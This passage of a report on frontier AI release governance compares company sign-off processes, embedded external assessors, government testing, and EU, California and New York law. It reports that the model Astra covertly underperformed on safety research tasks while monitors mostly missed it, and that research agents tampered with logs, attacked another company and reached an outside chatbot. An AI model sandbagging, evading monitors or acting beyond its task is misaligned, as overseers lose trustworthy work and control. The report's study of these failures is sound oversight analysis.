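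The critics have the better argument on this point. When monitoring becomes less reliable, a developer needs stronger evidence of good behavior, but Astra's awareness of tests weakened that evidence too. Most of OpenAI's results also compare Astra with Sol, while the standard in its framework is whether the remaining risk is low enough. A model that misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but does twice as much damage each time creates the same expected harm. OpenAI had good evidence that Astra improved on Sol, but it relied on judgment to conclude that the improvement was sufficient.

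### What happened after the release

After an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on September 20, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. During that pause, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 would probably be late. The incident involved a research model, so it is evidence about OpenAI's containment, not about the public version of Astra.

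A later finding bears more directly on the decision to release. In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented them as safety research, and about 16 percent when it presented them as capabilities research. Sol showed almost no difference. Around the time of the launch, Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, had said he was very worried that Astra was sabotaging its own work on safety tasks it disliked. The AI Security Institute had found no such sabotage in its tests before release.

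The behavior involved poor work, not cyberattacks, and OpenAI thinks Astra would arguably have been right to refuse many of the tasks openly. But nobody had told Astra to hide anything, and the company's monitors mostly missed the behavior. OpenAI's case for release had relied on Astra's evasion appearing largely when testers asked for it.

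## Who approves a release and what the law requires

OpenAI's leaders decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and no American statute required anyone outside the company to agree. Approval at the other American developers also starts with a few people inside the company. Outside assessors and regulators now see more evidence than they did a year ago, but few of them can stop a release.

### Sign-off inside the companies

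At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. The advisers work for the executives who can overrule them, so the committee is the more independent check. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the committee could halt a release, but the committee still depends on the company's staff to tell it when there is a reason to do so.

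At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment can proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the decision afterward, and their approval is required only when the company relies heavily on marginal risk. The policy does not cover disagreements between the chief executive and the officer.

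Anthropic gives its employees unusually good ways to object. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted report. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and if the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on these complaints, including those that turn out to be unfounded. These channels help an employee who knows of a broken rule, but they do not let that employee delay a release.

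Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, a model that had reached a critical capability level could become generally available only after the appropriate internal council found the safety case adequate.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Experts who draft the Risk Report | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal council |
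| Who can object | Board committee, which can halt a release | Employees, through feedback and breach reports; the board and trust in marginal-risk cases | No separate body named in the 2025 framework |

At all three companies, the people who approve releases are also responsible for revenue and release dates. Unlike its rules for release, OpenAI's guidelines for training runs let a single senior reviewer veto a run.

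### OpenAI's gates from research to release

The three stages OpenAI described in November 2026 require approval at two points. At each point, the company reviews the model and its safeguards, and may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

A model must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily monitors can detect misbehavior before it can leave the isolated research environment. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for the public. Employees who code with the model must generally use a tool that checks risky actions and sends them back to the user. OpenAI monitors all the model's output at this stage and looks especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

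Before public release, OpenAI also tests the safeguards with automated attacks and reviews the alerts its monitors raised while employees were using the model. This review is sensible because months of real work may reveal habits that a short test would miss. However, it covers only behavior that the monitors flagged, and they mostly missed Astra's poor work on safety research.

The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each gate but does not have to. It has a firmer role after an incident. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish the incident, and if people disagree, the group decides.

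### When Anthropic must let outsiders review its reports

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report both covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and has a public version that leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. A model that crossed only the threshold for novel biological weapons would not trigger a review, however heavily Anthropic redacted the report. The trust can also request a review at any time.

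The redaction condition is based on the idea that outsiders can judge an open report for themselves. They can judge its argument, but they can't check whether the tests took place as described. Anthropic sometimes invites reviews that its policy doesn't require, and says it is working toward making them a regular practice.

Under the independence rules, a reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire it. Individual reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewer, and the trust must approve it. Reviewers see the report with almost no redactions and can publish their criticisms, apart from confidential details.

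The main weakness of the review process is its timing. The chief executive approves the report before it goes to the board and trust, and Anthropic sends it to reviewers within a week after that. Reviewers then have 30 days to comment, so their verdict could arrive 37 days after the board received the report, and even longer after the chief executive approved it. Risk Reports also appear every three to six months, not with each release. A damning review might embarrass Anthropic into withdrawing a model, but it would come too late to prevent the launch. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report.

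The company also commissions a roughly annual check on whether it followed its own procedures. That check leaves out whether the decisions were right.

### Assessors who work inside OpenAI

External testers have usually received a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing at this stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Testing the model alone would also miss some dangers that depend on the company's practices, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

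An *embedded assessor* works inside the company and examines its records, systems and staff practices. In September 2026, after the details of the Hugging Face breach came out, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access." OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations:

- **Apollo Research** has placed six people at OpenAI for four months. They are checking whether training rewards models for undermining their developers, whether models have tried to do so during tests or internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
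- **METR** is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It chooses its own priorities, but only within that run.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, is spending six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping OpenAI to monitor and debug training.

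The assessors have deeper access than outsiders have usually had, including to partly trained models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, but much less than an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

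The rules on publication matter as much as the access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that monitoring was switched off for some jobs, and no record proves it. If OpenAI declined to confirm the statement, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. Readers would be warned about the gap but wouldn't learn that monitoring had reportedly been switched off. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe the limits of its work as essential.

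The four evaluators are not equally independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would rule out assessors that have other significant business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He welcomes the program and calls the four good choices, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

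*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating serious findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week exercise, which could end before the next important training run begins. The announced terms cover access and publication but don't give assessors the power to delay a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

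NPR reports that a METR assessment of how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research prompted calls for new regulation.

### Testing by government institutes

Government testers have no product to sell, and they can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and attackers that companies and nonprofits don't have. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models under voluntary arrangements. They therefore need the companies' goodwill to get access, and a company could respond to harsh testing by providing its next model late.

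The institute's work on Astra shows the limits of its influence. It found that the model sometimes attacked targets outside its task, but OpenAI still decided whether to release it.

| Outside check | What it sees | Main doubt about independence | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's external reviewers | Nearly the whole Risk Report, but not necessarily the underlying systems | Anthropic proposes the reviewers | No, and the review may follow the launch |
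| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Selected models, data and monitoring systems | OpenAI sets the scope and approves contacts | No |
| Government institutes | The model and classified threat information, but little of the company's internal practice | They rely on voluntary access | Not by themselves |

A government can act on a tester's findings if another law allows it to. In June 2026, the US used export controls to cut off access to Claude Fable 5, although Congress had not written those controls to review AI models.

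### What a developer must show in the European Union

EU law requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The code of practice gives them one recognized way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties.

A signatory to the code must set criteria in advance for acceptable risk, using measurable tiers and a safety margin. Before release, it compares the model with those criteria. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. It may proceed only after a new assessment finds the risk acceptable. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models that are as safe as an earlier one and for providers that can't find a qualified evaluator.

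The provider records this reasoning in a *Model Report* and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under its framework for complying with the code, OpenAI records in this report why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgment. For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, which could happen often at the current pace of development.

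The AI Office does not approve the report before launch. The code lets a provider deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version. The provider also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could accept a fairly high risk and still follow the procedure.

The Commission's powers apply after that. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

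These are the strongest powers over frontier models in any of the laws compared here, though a recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests against them, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. With each new frontier model, the developer publishes a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessment. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

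SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties because it requires a developer to follow its framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model above a certain risk, releasing it anyway would break the law. But the developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It can also keep its more ambitious promises in another document. OpenAI has a separate framework for legal compliance and says its Preparedness Framework may go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaching one of those voluntary policies would not automatically break the law, though SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

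Developers must also report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. Most of the categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behavior. That category might cover the July breach at OpenAI. Nobody was hurt, and the agents were taking a cybersecurity test, but OpenAI had not designed the test to see whether they would tamper with logs and attack another company. A lawyer could argue either way about whether their behavior showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

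The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to a safety standard, because it prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments that brought the act closer to California's removed the prohibition. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

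| | European Union | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document for a release | Model Report to the AI Office | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
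| Approval before release | No | No | No |
| Power to order a withdrawal | Yes | None in the act | None in the act |

The American penalties are small for the companies they cover. A developer with $500 million in revenue, the minimum to count as large, would pay at most 0.2 percent of that revenue for one violation. For a developer with $20 billion, the maximum is 0.005 percent. Lawsuits and bad publicity may deter these companies more.

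*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, counts Illinois as the third state with a frontier AI law. All three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Technical standards and the missing pass mark

SB 53 requires developers to explain how they use national and international standards, but the main standards don't define how safe a model has to be.

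*ISO/IEC 42001*, an international standard for managing AI within an organization, requires the organization to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside auditor can certify that this management system exists and works. The certificate applies to the organization's management, so a company that tolerates a 1 in 100 yearly chance of disaster could hold the same certificate as one that tolerates 1 in a million.

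The *AI Risk Management Framework* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and has four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. It is useful for checking that nobody has forgotten a step, such as assigning responsibility for a risk. NIST states that the framework does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate.

European standards bodies are writing detailed standards for the AI Act on subjects such as risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. Once the Commission formally recognizes a standard, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the matching requirement. These standards mainly serve the Act's separate high-risk category, and they don't set a maximum allowed probability of a frontier model contributing to a mass-casualty attack.

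China has used numerical pass marks, though for a different purpose. Its 2024 technical standard for generative AI services requires acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of sampled test questions. A service must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Many of the questions concern politics, discrimination and other unwanted content. A 95 percent refusal rate would be far too low for questions about weapons, because attackers can keep trying.

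The example shows that a pass mark is easy to write once officials have agreed on a test. For catastrophic risk, the hard part is finding a test whose score means the same thing for every model. A standards body could start with rules for how to test, such as how much elicitation a test needs or how many red-teamers must attack a filter, and let a legislature set the limit on risk.

### Disclosure, licensing and the federal proposals

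A *disclosure* law lets a developer decide whether to release a model but requires it to explain the decision, while a *licensing* law requires it to get permission first. California and New York rely on disclosure, and the EU adds the power to intervene after release. China already requires providers of many public generative AI services to complete a security assessment and register before launch, which is close to licensing. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

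Three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law, would move toward licensing to different degrees. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- The **FRONTIER Act**, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
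- Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

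Under MONITOR's approval requirement, a model would stay off the market while the regulator was undecided. If the regulator had only the power to block, the release would go ahead unless the regulator acted. This difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is near a capability threshold. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, and requiring approval extends that burden to the government's decision.

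The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly opinion has moved. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the version introduced in July as a way to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules. By December, the bill's revised text left stronger state laws in place.

Hashim and colleagues observe that MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. They also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Even for the companies, a statute would have an advantage over informal pressure, because it could provide public criteria, a deadline for the decision and an appeal.

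### The case for and against approval before release

Requiring approval is most valuable when a mistake can't be undone, such as after a model's weights are released for download. It also helps careful developers, because their rivals could no longer gain months by skipping the same tests.

The most obvious cost is delay. Take the earlier model that would save 300 lives a year through medical research, and suppose that a review takes 60 days. The delay would cost:

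300 × 60 / 365 = about 49 lives

Suppose that without a review, some developers would release a model with no effective safeguards, and that each such release would add 0.4 attacks a year, each killing 10,000 people. If the model stayed in use for six months before anyone intervened, it would cause an expected 2,000 deaths. Reviews would prevent more deaths than they cause if they stopped such a release in at least one out of 40 applications.

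The result is different if bad applications are only slightly bad. In the biology safety case, a flaw in the monitoring raised the expected number of attacks from 0.0078 to about 0.036 a year, which adds about 140 expected deaths over six months. A 60-day review would have to find a flaw of this size in more than a third of applications to justify the delay. The figures are invented, but they show that the case for requiring approval depends heavily on how careless developers would be without it. A review that was quicker, or that ran alongside the developer's own testing, would not have to find flaws as often to be justified.

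Delay can also harm safety directly. If a developer needed permission for every change to an approved model, it could not fix a new jailbreak within 36 hours. A workable law would let developers make safety improvements immediately but require new approval when they added capabilities, tools or many more users.

Regulators would also need the expertise to understand what they were approving, but frontier companies can pay specialists far more than a government can. An official who can't judge a test of a novel threat may approve it because it looks complete or refuse it because it looks unfamiliar. Putting government evaluators inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would help them gain that expertise but wouldn't narrow the pay gap. It would also bring officials into daily contact with the people they supervise.

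That contact is one source of *regulatory capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The government's approval may have made airlines and passengers more confident in the aircraft than the evidence justified.

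Companies can also influence a law before any agency exists. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, served the company's business interests and would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Capture can also lead to stricter rules, since large companies may welcome a demanding license that smaller rivals can't afford.

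Disclosure has these problems too, since somebody still has to understand the reports and companies still lobby over what goes into them. But it makes mistakes easier for the public to notice, because outsiders can read the evidence and disagree. Licensing could have the same benefit if the law required the regulator to publish the safety case, its reasons for the decision and any dissent.

The strongest case is for a narrow license covering the release of downloadable weights and of models at the highest capability levels, where a wrong decision is hardest to reverse. Less capable models that stay on a developer's own servers could remain under disclosure rules, backed by a power like the Commission's to order a withdrawal. A license that applied only to public release would not cover a breakout like the one in July 2026. To address that danger, the regulator would also need some authority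 over training and internal deployment.
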